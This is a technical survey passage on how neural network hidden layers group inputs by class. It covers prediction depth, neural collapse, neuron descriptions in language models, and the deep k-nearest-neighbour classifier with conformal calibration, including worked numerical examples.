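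Neighbours are least informative around layer 34, where a few very simple pictures, such as blobs on a plain background, were neighbours of almost every picture. One of them was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 pictures, so the labels of such neighbours would be of little use to a DkNN.

The sudden rise depends partly on the measure and the task. When Doimo and colleagues measured each layer's overall similarity to the output, the similarity rose steadily from the early layers on, much like the accuracy of linear probes. For handwritten digits, 78% of neighbours had the right label even when the images were compared by their raw pixels, and for CIFAR-10 the share rose more smoothly than for ImageNet. Doimo and colleagues tested the ImageNet networks on their training pictures, so the neighbourhoods of new pictures may be less orderly.

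### The layer at which a prediction settles

In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) classified individual pictures using nearest-neighbour classifiers (k = 30) placed at points from the input to the softmax. A picture's prediction depth is the earliest layer at which the classifier's answer, and those of all later classifiers, match the network's final answer. For example, if the network's final answer is "cat" and the classifiers at five successive layers give dog, cat, dog, cat and cat, the prediction depth is the fourth of those layers.

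In small networks trained on four sets of small pictures, this depth was clearly linked to difficulty. Predictions settled in the earliest layers for clothing, then for house numbers, then for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and in the latest layers for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Within each set, predictions that settled in earlier layers were more likely to be correct, and networks trained on different random parts of the data agreed on them more often. Networks also learned the pictures with these predictions earlier in training, and an attacker had to alter those pictures more to change the prediction.

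Baldock and colleagues then trained 250 copies of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, leaving out a different tenth of the pictures each time, so they could compare a picture's prediction depth in networks that had trained on it and networks that had not. Predictions for small garden birds settled in early layers in both cases. Predictions for birds flying against a blue sky also settled in early layers if the network had not trained on them, but usually on "aeroplane". If it had trained on them as birds, the predictions settled only in late layers. Predictions for ostriches settled in late layers without training on those pictures and in early layers with it. Predictions for unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird settled in late layers in both cases.

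The flying birds contradict Papernot and McDaniel's claim that every mistaken input starts out in its correct class. If we judge an input's class by the training pictures nearest to it, these birds were among the aeroplanes almost from the start.

Pictures like the ostriches fit the claim much better. Baldock and colleagues picked the 100 clearest cases of this kind and tested them as pictures the network had not trained on. The neighbours at layer 4 gave the right class for 98% of them, while the full network was right for only 25%. The correct label was available in an early layer, and later layers moved the pictures to another class. However, the selection favoured this result, because a picture qualified partly by having early neighbours that matched its true label when the network had trained on it. Picking out such pictures therefore requires knowing their true labels.

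In another experiment, Baldock and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures random labels. The network eventually learned these labels, but in its earlier layers a picture's nearest neighbours still indicated its original class. Only later layers grouped the pictures by their assigned labels. A cat labelled "truck" shares nothing with trucks that the early layers could detect, so these layers must group pictures by what they show.

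### Neural collapse

Grouping by label can go much further if training continues after the network has learned to classify its training pictures. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied three families of convolutional networks on seven image collections. They kept training the networks long after the error on the training pictures had practically reached zero, and observed four changes in the last hidden layer:

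1. The representations of all training pictures in a class move towards their average, the class mean, until almost no variation within the class remains.
2. The class means move to equal distances from their common centre and spread out as evenly as possible.
3. The output layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
4. As a result, the network simply chooses the class whose mean is nearest.

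The first change is usually expressed as a ratio. If Σ_W describes the variation of pictures around their own class mean, and Σ_B the variation of the class means around their centre, then one common version is

NC1 = tr(Σ_W) / tr(Σ_B)

where the trace, tr, adds up the variation over all neurons. NC1 is 0 if every picture lies exactly on its class mean. In the second change, the cosine of the angle between any two of C class means, measured from their centre, approaches −1/(C − 1). For ten classes, this gives an angle of about 96 degrees.

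The "furry" and "small" neurons show how the two conditions differ. All cats lie at (1, 1), so there is no variation within the class. But the four classes form a square, in which a cat is closer to a dog than to a truck. Full collapse would need at least three neurons and would place the classes at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, where a cat is as far from a dog as from a truck. The layer would then represent only a picture's label and no longer the similarity between furry things.

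Even full collapse does not guarantee label detectors. Papyan and colleagues' definition allows any rotation of the class means, so the classes need not line up with single neurons.

According to *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022), the deepest layer of a real network usually comes closer to full collapse than intermediate layers do, but never reaches it exactly. In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025), Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli proved that the best possible weights for these two kinds of network produce an almost collapsed last hidden layer, and that this layer is closer to full collapse in deeper networks. The proof assumes that classes are equally common and that large weights are penalized. It doesn't guarantee that training finds the best weights.

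### How far back the collapse reaches

Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, measured the same properties in every hidden layer of three smaller networks, again after the training error had reached zero. They found some collapse in most layers. Variation within classes shrank mainly in the earlier layers and then levelled off, but the angles between class means kept improving towards the last layer. For digits and house numbers, choosing the nearest class mean reproduced the network's answers well before the last layer. For CIFAR-100, it did so only in the final layers, and training did not noticeably reduce the variation within classes.

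Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, used linear probes to find the point after which further layers add little accuracy. They give the first layer at which a probe exceeds 95% or 98% of the network's final accuracy:

| Network | Training data | 95% of final accuracy | 98% of final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
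| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | Layer 7 | Layer 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | Layer 8 | Layer 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | Layer 20 | Layer 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | Layer 29 | Layer 30 |

Masarczyk and colleagues call the remaining layers "the tunnel". In VGG-19, the tunnel packs each class more tightly around its mean and moves the means further apart. In most of their experiments, the layer just before the tunnel was also the best for telling apart classes the network had never seen, and accuracy on these classes fell inside the tunnel. The layer before the tunnel therefore still contained features useful for other classes, and the tunnel discarded many of them as it sorted pictures by label.

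However, when Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their values before training, the network performed much worse. VGG-19 therefore needs its later layers to produce the answer, even though a probe can read the label at layer 7.

Adding layers mostly lengthens the tunnel. In Masarczyk and colleagues' fully connected networks, the tunnel began at the fourth layer whatever the total depth. Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern when they measured the first layer at which choosing the nearest class mean classifies almost all training pictures correctly. Once a network was deep enough, this layer stayed in about the same place as they added more layers. It moved deeper when they gave more of the pictures random labels.

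The depth at which a network sorts inputs by class also depends on how it is trained. Baldock and colleagues trained one network with very small learning steps and a loss that did not reward confident answers. It sorted its training pictures by class only in the last layers, and it was barely more accurate than an untrained network. The researchers caution that many other factors may have contributed.

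These measurements of collapse come from training pictures. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse in the same way on test pictures. It also describes cases where more collapse in training accompanied worse results on new data. Galanti and colleagues cite evidence that the last hidden layer collapses even when all the labels are random, so tight clusters there can come from the labels alone, without any feature that the members of a class share.

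### Networks trained without labels

Self-supervised networks learn from pictures without labels, so any grouping by class in their layers can't come from label detection. Some learn to give altered copies of one picture similar representations, and others learn to fill in hidden parts of a picture.

*Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning* (Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues, 2023) found that the representations of self-supervised networks cluster by class, and that they match real classes better than random ones. The match held for both broad and narrow classes, and it improved with depth and as training went on. Nearest-neighbour classification, which uses labels only to count the neighbours' votes, has become a standard test for such networks, as *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) notes.

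*Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks* (2025) compares a self-supervised convolutional network with a supervised one on categories that were new to both. In the self-supervised network, clusters matched broad categories well at every depth. In the supervised network, the match was weaker in the early layers and improved towards the output. The self-supervised network also had a clear cluster for reptiles, which the supervised one lacked. Shared features can evidently produce broad groups without labels, so such groups in the middle layers of a classifier are not evidence that its neurons detect classes.

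Depth alone doesn't make a layer sort inputs by class either. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compares a supervised vision transformer with four self-supervised ones. In most of them, useful features built up fairly evenly across the layers, but AIM, which learns to predict the next patch of a picture, did best in its middle layers. Similarly, in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026), probes identified the type of texture best from the middle of iGPT, which learns to generate pictures, and from the last layer of the other models.

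The last layers of a classifier have to produce the label, whereas those of AIM and iGPT have to produce patches or pixels, for which the picture's class is of limited use. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* extends this pattern to networks that predict quantities instead of classes. The later hidden layers of these networks also collapse, but onto the few directions needed to express those quantities.

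## What do neurons detect in a language model, whose label is the next token?

A language model is also a classifier, and its labels are the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, which are words or pieces of words. It reads a text as a series of tokens and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The correct label is the token that actually comes next, so every position in a text is a labelled example.

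An image classifier takes pixels as input and has words as labels, but a language model's inputs and labels are both tokens, so it is easy to confuse a feature with a label. A neuron that is active on the word "cat" detects a feature of the text. A label detector for "cat" would be active where "cat" comes next, for example after "the mouse ran away from the", even if the text has not mentioned a cat. No neuron could do this perfectly, because the next word might also be "kitchen", so at best a neuron can track how likely "cat" is.

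### Describing a neuron by its input or its output

Most language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The neurons in this section belong to the transformer's MLP layers, which process each token separately. A neuron computes its activation from the residual stream, multiplies its output weights by it, and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

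An input-based description names the text that activates a neuron, as the studies of image classifiers did with pictures. An output-based description names the tokens that the neuron makes more or less likely. If v is the list of the neuron's output weights, its effect on the token scores is

w = W_U v

Each row of W_U belongs to one token, so w contains one number per token. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, the vocabulary has four tokens, and a neuron has the output weights (0.5, 2). For "The", whose row is (1, 1), the effect is 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 2.5. At an activation of 0.5, the neuron adds half of this to the score. If the four tokens were equally likely before, the softmax gives the probabilities in the last column:

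| Token | Row of W_U | Effect (w) | Added to score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (1, 1) | 2.5 | 1.25 | 54.8% |
| the | (1, −1) | −1.5 | −0.75 | 7.4% |
| Dogs | (−1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 33.3% |
| dogs | (−1, −1) | −2.5 | −1.25 | 4.5% |

If a neuron is active on full stops and raises the probability of capitalised words, it can be correctly described as detecting "end of a sentence", based on its input, or "capitalised words", based on its output. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports neurons that are active on punctuation that ends a sentence, and that raise the probability of most capitalised tokens and lower that of most lowercase ones. "However" and "Finally" are among the capitalised tokens that gain most, while proper nouns and the symbols of chemical elements become less likely. A few lowercase tokens such as "amazon" and "wordpress"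 also gain, probably because they often follow a full stop in web addresses. These neurons promote a feature that thousands of labels share, rather than any single label.

The calculation treats the neuron's output as if it went straight to the unembedding matrix. This is nearly true in the last layer, where only a normalisation step comes between them. An earlier neuron's output also passes through later layers, which can change its effect.

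### Which features have their own neuron?

Gurnee and colleagues took over 100 features and looked for neurons that detect them in seven Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech and people's occupations. The researchers used sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 recognises a feature well, a single neuron is enough to identify it, at least in the test data.

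Gurnee and colleagues scored each probe by its precision (the share of examples it picks out that have the feature) and its recall (the share of examples with the feature that it picks out). High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the feature, or to several unrelated things, while low recall with high precision suggests something narrower. All the features were properties of the text itself, so the probes looked for feature detectors rather than label detectors. Gurnee and colleagues mention probing for properties of the next token, such as whether it is a verb, only as future work.

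In the early layers, they tested 21 compounds such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many single neurons distinguished a compound almost perfectly from other word pairs containing one of its words. But in a much larger collection of text, the same neurons were active for a great many unrelated word sequences. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of that neuron's 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe", so its top examples alone would have been as misleading as those of AlexNet's butterfly unit.

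The model can still recognise the compound by combining neurons. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security", though each also responds to many other things. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word sequence in the data. Word pairs can share a neuron without interfering with each other because only one pair can end at a given token. The weights are indirect evidence that such sharing is common in early layers. In theory, sharing neurons requires large input weights and strongly negative biases, and this pattern was most pronounced in the first quarter of the layers.

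In the middle layers, by contrast, single neurons appeared to detect features of a whole passage, such as being in French, in the programming language Go or from a US patent document. One neuron is active on the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that word. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such features are useful enough to have a neuron each, and that sharing neurons would be harder because several features can be present at once.

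In the smallest model, fixing the activation of a single one of these neurons at zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8% on average and left other text almost unaffected. In the largest model, which has about 40 times as many neurons, doing the same raised the error by only 0.2%. As in image classifiers, a neuron can reliably detect a feature even if the network doesn't depend heavily on that neuron.

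Even the clearest of these neurons don't quite match their names. The French neuron also responds to French names in text in other languages, and many of the code neurons ignore comments in the code. Neurons that picked out the names of athletes in a particular sport responded to most words about that sport, except for the "hockey" neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada. Another neuron was almost perfect at recognising the titles of scientific papers in the test data, but in ordinary text less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. A probe's score depends on which negative examples the researchers include, and they can easily miss rare ones.

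The effect of model size depends on the feature. Some features, including facts about people, had a dedicated neuron only in larger models, while the neurons for compound words and parts of speech changed little with size. For other features, the best single neuron matched less well as models grew. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that where a small model has one neuron for words in capitals, a large model may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

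### Testing the two kinds of description

Most automated methods for describing neurons use only the neurons' inputs. They collect the texts that activate a neuron most and have a language model describe what those texts have in common. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with two output-based ones. One is the calculation shown above, with the final normalisation included. The other holds the neuron at a high activation while the model reads 32 random pieces of text, and records which token scores change most. In both cases, a language model turns the list of tokens into a description.

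They applied these methods to 2,560 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and to 9,600 features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from three other models. They then tested each description in two ways:

- **Input test:** A language model writes five sentences that should activate the neuron according to the description and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the neuron more on average.
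- **Output test:** The model writes text while the researchers amplify the neuron, and then while they amplify each of two random others. A language model reads the description and guesses which text belongs to it. Guessing at random would succeed a third of the time.

Input-based descriptions did better on the input test and output-based ones on the output test, often by large margins, up to 15% to 30%. Descriptions that combined all three methods usually did best on both tests. For Google's Gemma 2, they improved on the best single method by 6% to 10%. The main exception was the input test for the Llama neurons, where a more elaborate input-based method did best. It writes several descriptions and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations.

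The output test was hard for every method. For neurons and other features in the MLP layers, even the best descriptions succeeded only 45% to 50% of the time, compared with about 66% for features of the residual stream. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP features are harder to steer because each MLP layer changes the stream only a little. They also call the test fairly noisy. The calculation from output weights improved with depth, as one would expect if later layers alter what early neurons write.

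Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 autoencoder features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For 23, the output-based description was a broader version of the input-based one, and for the other 23, the two described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war, which helps the model write "trade war" or "bidding war". Neither "business" nor "war" would be an adequate name. Names for neurons in image classifiers could be incomplete in the same way, because most researchers base them only on the pictures that activate the neurons.

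### Neurons that promote an answer

If some late neurons promote particular tokens, changing their activations should change the model's answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the scores of the five most likely next tokens, which left 257 neurons with a substantial contribution. From these, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

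| Group | Layers (of 0 to 31) | Examples of what the neurons respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 3 to 20 | The word "capital"; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 0 to 21 | The word "state"; statehood |
| Dallas | 0 and 5 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 6 and 21 | Texas |
| "Say a capital" | 17 to 23 | The word "is" in statements about state capitals |
| "Say Austin" | 30 and 31 | Words ending in "un" |

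The "say Austin" neurons, which are in the last two layers, come closest to being label detectors, but the automatic description of one of them is a spelling pattern rather than the city's name. The "say a capital" neurons promote a whole category of labels. One of them is active on the word "is" just before the name of a capital, so it responds to the kind of word that should come next.

Arora and colleagues then strengthened, weakened or reversed the activations of each group. Changing any group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. They chose the neurons by hand and set the strength of the change separately for each group, which made these effects easier to obtain. Their test of one "say a capital" neuron on 50 such questions is more convincing. By varying its activation between zero and twice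 its normal value, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most questions.

Arora and colleagues also measured how few neurons a task requires, using the base version of the same model. The model had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers", which needs "like", not "likes". They kept the activations of selected neurons and replaced all the others with their averages. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of its preference for the correct form. They also tried this with the numbers that the MLP layers add to the residual stream, each of which mixes the outputs of many neurons. With one of their two selection methods, they needed about 100 times as many of these numbers as neurons. This resembles the result for AlexNet, where random mixtures of filters matched fewer concepts than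 single filters did.

Even if a task depends on few neurons, each of them may have more than one meaning. One of the 200 could also respond to unrelated word sequences in other texts, as the early neurons in Pythia do, and contribute to many other tasks.

### Words in the middle layers

The "Texas" neurons track a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, looks for such words in whole layers. Anthropic's researchers measured how small changes to the residual stream h at layer ℓ affect the final residual stream, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts to obtain a matrix J_ℓ for each layer. Apart from a normalisation step, the layer's word scores are then

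scores = W_U J_ℓ h

The calculation for single neurons leaves out J_ℓ, as if later layers passed everything on unchanged. Including J_ℓ makes the scores more informative in the middle layers, because it accounts for what later layers typically do.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the highest-scoring words were mostly meaningless in roughly the first third of the layers. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, many of them named things that were neither the current token nor the next one. In the last layers, they switched to the next token. In one test, the model had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". At the piece "ook", "orange" scored high in the middle layers, and "edly", the next piece of the word, scored high in the last layers. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared first and "seven" appeared in later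 layers.

These words affect the model's answer. When researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" appeared in the middle layers. Replacing the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

Middle layers therefore hold content tied to output words, but those words are often not the label at that position. "Orange" is in the vocabulary, so it is a possible label, but here it represents what the model is concentrating on. In a language model, almost any feature with a short name is also a possible label, so matching a direction to a word can't show whether the direction represents the feature or the label.

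This content is also a small part of what the layers represent, never accounting for more than 10% of the variation in their activations. Removing it changed few predictions in ordinary text but severely reduced accuracy on multi-step questions. It also doesn't appear to align with single neurons. MLP layers amplified the directions for words up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but they amplified the output directions of single neurons no more than random ones.

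The model can also use a feature without representing its name. When the researchers asked it to continue a passage that needed an adjective, it supplied one, but "adjective" was not among the high-scoring words at any position. When they asked what part of speech should come next, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage.

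## How does a deep k-nearest-neighbour model use the hidden layers?

A deep k-nearest-neighbour model (DkNN) finds an input's nearest neighbours in the training data at every layer of a trained network. It uses their labels to predict the input's class and to estimate how well the training data support that prediction. This changes how the prediction is made but leaves the network's weights unchanged, and it does not try to identify what individual neurons detect. Papernot and McDaniel chose nearest neighbours over linear probes because neighbours link each prediction to particular training examples.

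### The algorithm

Before the DkNN can classify anything, the network processes all the training examples, and the DkNN stores each example's label and its representation at every layer. The DkNN also needs a calibration set of labelled examples not used in training.

For a new input x, the DkNN finds the k nearest neighbours at each layer. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two representations a and b:

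cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine ignores the length of a representation, so doubling all of an input's activations would not change its neighbours. Comparing x with every training example would be slow, so Papernot and McDaniel use locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts representations into buckets so that similar ones tend to share a bucket. They then compare x only with the examples in matching buckets.

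The labels of the k neighbours at layer λ form a list, Ω_λ. For each candidate label j, the DkNN counts the neighbours at all layers that have a different label. This count is the nonconformity of x with j:

α(x, j) = Σ_λ |{i ∈ Ω_λ : i ≠ j}|

A count means little until one knows what is normal, so the DkNN also computes the nonconformity of every calibration example with its true label. If A is the list of these scores, the empirical p-value of label j is the share of them that are at least as high as the new input's score:

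p_j(x) = |{α ∈ A : α ≥ α(x, j)}| / |A|

The DkNN predicts the label with the largest p-value. It reports that p-value as the prediction's credibility and 1 minus the second-largest p-value as its confidence.

### A worked case

Suppose a network has three layers, k is 5, and ten calibration examples have the scores 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. The DkNN receives an ordinary picture of a cat and a picture of a cat that someone has altered to cause an error. All their neighbours are cats or dogs:

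| | Ordinary cat | Altered cat |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours at layer 1 | 3 cats, 2 dogs | 4 cats, 1 dog |
| Neighbours at layer 2 | 4 cats, 1 dog | 2 cats, 3 dogs |
| Neighbours at layer 3 | 5 cats, 0 dogs | 0 cats, 5 dogs |
| Nonconformity with "cat" | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 |
| Nonconformity with "dog" | 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 | 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 |
| p-value of "cat" | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| p-value of "dog" | 0 | 0.2 |
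| Prediction | Cat | Dog |
| Confidence | 1 | 0.9 |
| Credibility | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A credibility of 0.4 means that four of the ten calibration examples fit their own labels no better than this picture fits "cat", so it is not a bad result. The altered picture's credibility is lower, at 0.2, but a threshold strict enough to reject it would also reject the two calibration examples that score 0.2 or less.

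The calibration scores affect the prediction only when there are ties. The label with the most neighbours always has the lowest nonconformity, so its p-value is the largest or tied for the largest. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on kNN and kNN Based Models* (2020) notes that the prediction depends on the sum of the votes across all layers. "Cat" gets 12 of the 15 votes for the ordinary cat, and "dog" gets 9 of 15 for the altered one.

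Confidence shows only whether a second label has support, so it can be high even when no label has support. Suppose a third picture has 4 cats, 4 dogs, 4 cars and 3 trucks among its 15 neighbours. Its nonconformity is 11 or 12 with every label, which is higher than any calibration score, so all its p-values are 0. The confidence is then 1, the credibility is 0, and the formula does not select a label because all the labels tie. Papernot and McDaniel say such ties are rare in practice. They found high confidence for most inputs and rely mainly on credibility.

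### What conformal prediction guarantees

The p-values come from conformal prediction, a general method for measuring the certainty of a classifier's predictions. Its original form retrains the classifier for every new input, which would take too long with a neural network. The DkNN uses a faster form, called inductive conformal prediction, which trains the network once and compares all new inputs with the same calibration set.

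Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new input would be equally probable in any order. This is true if they are independent draws from the same source. The new input's score with its true label is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, where n is the number of calibration examples. The standard p-value therefore counts the new input too:

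p = (number of calibration scores at least as high + 1) / (n + 1)

With this formula, the true label gets a p-value of 0.1 or less for at most 10% of inputs, and the same holds for any other threshold. The DkNN's formula leaves out both additions of 1. Including them would raise the ordinary cat's credibility in the worked case from 0.4 to 5/11, or 0.45, but with 750 calibration examples the difference is at most 1/751.

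Conformal methods usually output a set of labels. *DANCE* (2026), which also uses nearest neighbours, scores a label by how far down the list of neighbours it first appears. It keeps the n + 1 correction and picks a cut-off so that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If we apply the same rule to the DkNN's scores for the altered cat, the set includes "cat" (2/11) and "dog" (3/11) but not "car" or "truck" (1/11 each). The answer "cat or dog" is more useful than "dog" with a confidence of 0.9, which a reader could easily mistake for a 90% chance that the picture shows a dog.

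The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets and future inputs. *Conformal and kNN Predictive Uncertainty Quantification Algorithms in Metric Spaces* (2025) points out that, for one particular set of training data, the inductive form gives only an approximate guarantee. The guarantee also does not cover adversarial examples or unfamiliar kinds of input, because these do not come from the same source as the calibration set. Experiments are needed to test whether such inputs receive low credibility.

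Papernot later co-wrote *p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022), which criticises the DkNN's estimates of uncertainty as not "statistically well-founded". *p-DkNN* uses standard statistical tests to compare the distances to neighbours of different classes. The original DkNN uses distances only to select the neighbours, so an input far from all the training data can still get a high credibility if its nearest neighbours share a label.

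### Settings and accuracy

Papernot and McDaniel tested the DkNN on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and 43 kinds of traffic sign (GTSRB), using small convolutional networks with four or five layers. After trying various settings, they chose k = 75 neighbours per layer, so an input has 300 neighbours in total in a four-layer network. For calibration, they took 750 examples from the test data for each set of digits, and 850 for the traffic signs because there are more classes.

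Two other groups of researchers have compared the DkNN with the plain network using the same kinds of network. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, rebuilt it for MNIST, and Dziedzic and colleagues ran it on four sets of images, including small pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST):

| Study | Data | Plain network | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and McDaniel | MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% |
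| Papernot and McDaniel | SVHN | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| Papernot and McDaniel | GTSRB | 93.4% | 93.6% |
| Sitawarin and Wagner | MNIST | 99.24% | 98.83% |
| Dziedzic and colleagues | MNIST | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Dziedzic and colleagues | FashionMNIST | 90.5% | 89.7% |
| Dziedzic and colleagues | SVHN | 90.2% | 90.4% |
| Dziedzic and colleagues | GTSRB | 92.8% | 93.0% |

The DkNN is about as accurate as the network it uses. The largest drop in accuracy is 0.8 percentage points, on images of clothing. Sitawarin and Wagner's DkNN is 0.41 points less accurate than their network, a difference of about 38 of their 9,250 test digits. According to Papernot and Frosst, the DkNN and the network typically disagree on inputs that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence.

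A DkNN can reach similar accuracy even if some of its layers do not sort inputs by class. It also searches the output layer, whose neurons stand for labels, so a quarter of the votes in a four-layer network come from that layer. If the neighbours in an early layer are spread evenly over the classes, they add about the same amount to every label's nonconformity, and the prediction depends on the later layers.

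### Must a misclassified input leave its correct class?

Papernot and McDaniel search every layer because, they argue, a misclassified input begins in its correct class, so some layer must have moved it out. This follows if every layer assigns the input exactly one class, since an input classed as "cat" at the first layer and "dog" at the last must stop being classed as "cat" at some layer. But hidden layers have no labels of their own, so the argument needs a rule for deciding which class a representation belongs to.

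One possible rule is to assign each representation the class of what the original picture shows. The altered cat is then a cat at every layer and never leaves its class. Another is to assign the class that the remaining layers compute from the representation. But they compute "dog" from each of the altered cat's representations, and the whole network computes "dog" from its pixels, so under this rule the picture was never in the class "cat".

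The DkNN uses the labels of the nearest training examples. Under this rule, an input's class can change between layers, but it may already be wrong at the start. Papernot and McDaniel argue that the input begins in its correct class "by definition" and that a later layer moves it to the wrong one. The first claim relies on what the picture shows and the second on closeness to other inputs, so the argument works only if both rules give the same class at the start.

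Even for handwritten digits, the nearest neighbours in raw pixels do not always give the right class. Sitawarin and Wagner classified digits this way and got 95.74% right. For the other 4%, or about 390 test digits, the neighbours indicated a wrong class before the first layer had processed the image. Baldock and colleagues found a similar case in colour photographs, where flying birds lay among aeroplanes almost from the start.

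In many early layers, an input's neighbours also come from a mix of classes, so an altered input has no clear class to move away from. Papernot and McDaniel counted the different labels among an input's 75 neighbours and found fewer towards the output, even for unaltered pictures. Frosst and colleagues measured how mixed the classes were throughout a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. During training, the mixing stayed about constant or increased in the first three blocks and fell steadily only in the final block. In a small network for handwritten digits, it fell in every layer, which they attribute to digits being easier to separate by their pixels.

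The argument is more plausible for adversarial examples, because the early layers may still place them near their original class. But whether they do depends on the picture and the attack, and does not follow from how networks compute their answers.

### How calibration allows for mixed layers

The DkNN does not need every layer to identify the class. Suppose the first layer in the worked case responded only to brightness, and the training data had four equally common classes. An average of 3.75 of the five neighbours at this layer would have a different label from the input. The calibration examples' scores would rise by the same average amount, so an ordinary cat would not look suspicious just because its neighbours at the first layer had mixed labels.

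A mixed layer still makes faults harder to notice. The number of neighbours with other labels at this layer would usually vary by chance between three and five. This variation could easily hide one or two unexpected neighbours in a later layer. If all the layers before the last were equally uninformative, an altered cat that the last layer placed among dogs would get the same scores as an ordinary dog, and the DkNN could not detect the error.

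The method therefore depends on a weaker condition than the one in Papernot and McDaniel's argument. In at least some layers, ordinary inputs must have more neighbours from the predicted class than faulty inputs do. Frosst and colleagues describe the detection of unfamiliar data in this way. They also trained networks to mix the classes more in their hidden layers, and found that the DkNN's credibility then matched its accuracy on adversarial examples more closely. The method evidently does not need layers that sort inputs cleanly by class, and such layers may not be the most useful kind.

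Adding up the counts from all the layers loses some information. An input with three unexpected neighbours has a nonconformity of 3 whether all three are in the first layer or all three are in the last. If ordinary inputs have neighbours with mixed labels in the first layer and uniform labels in the last, the second case is much more unusual, but both get the same credibility.

scio's *DkNN*, a software implementation, has an option that compares each layer with its own calibration scores before combining the results. Another option compares an input only with calibration examples from the candidate class, which would help if some classes normally have more mixed neighbours than others. Both are off by default. Calibrating by class also needs more data, because 850 examples spread over 43 kinds of traffic sign leave only about 20 for each.

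### Memory, search time and the choice of layers

A plain network doesn't need its training data after training, but a DkNN has to store each training example's representation at every layer. In Papernot and McDaniel's digit network, the three convolutional layers produce 12,544, 3,200 and 128 numbers, and the output layer produces 10. Storing these for 60,000 training pictures takes about 3.8 gigabytes at four bytes per number, compared with 47 megabytes for the pictures.

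An exact search is also slow. Comparing one new digit with all the stored representations takes about 950 million multiplications, while classifying it with the network takes fewer than 9 million. Hashing avoids most of these comparisons but may miss some true neighbours.

*Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) raises the question of whether the DkNN can handle large datasets. It cites a system by Dubey and colleagues that searches more than a billion images with an approximate method. That system saves work by joining the representations from all layers, compressing them and searching once. It also averages the network's outputs for the neighbours instead of counting their labels. The system shows that a single search of this size is feasible, but not that the DkNN could run a separate one at every layer.

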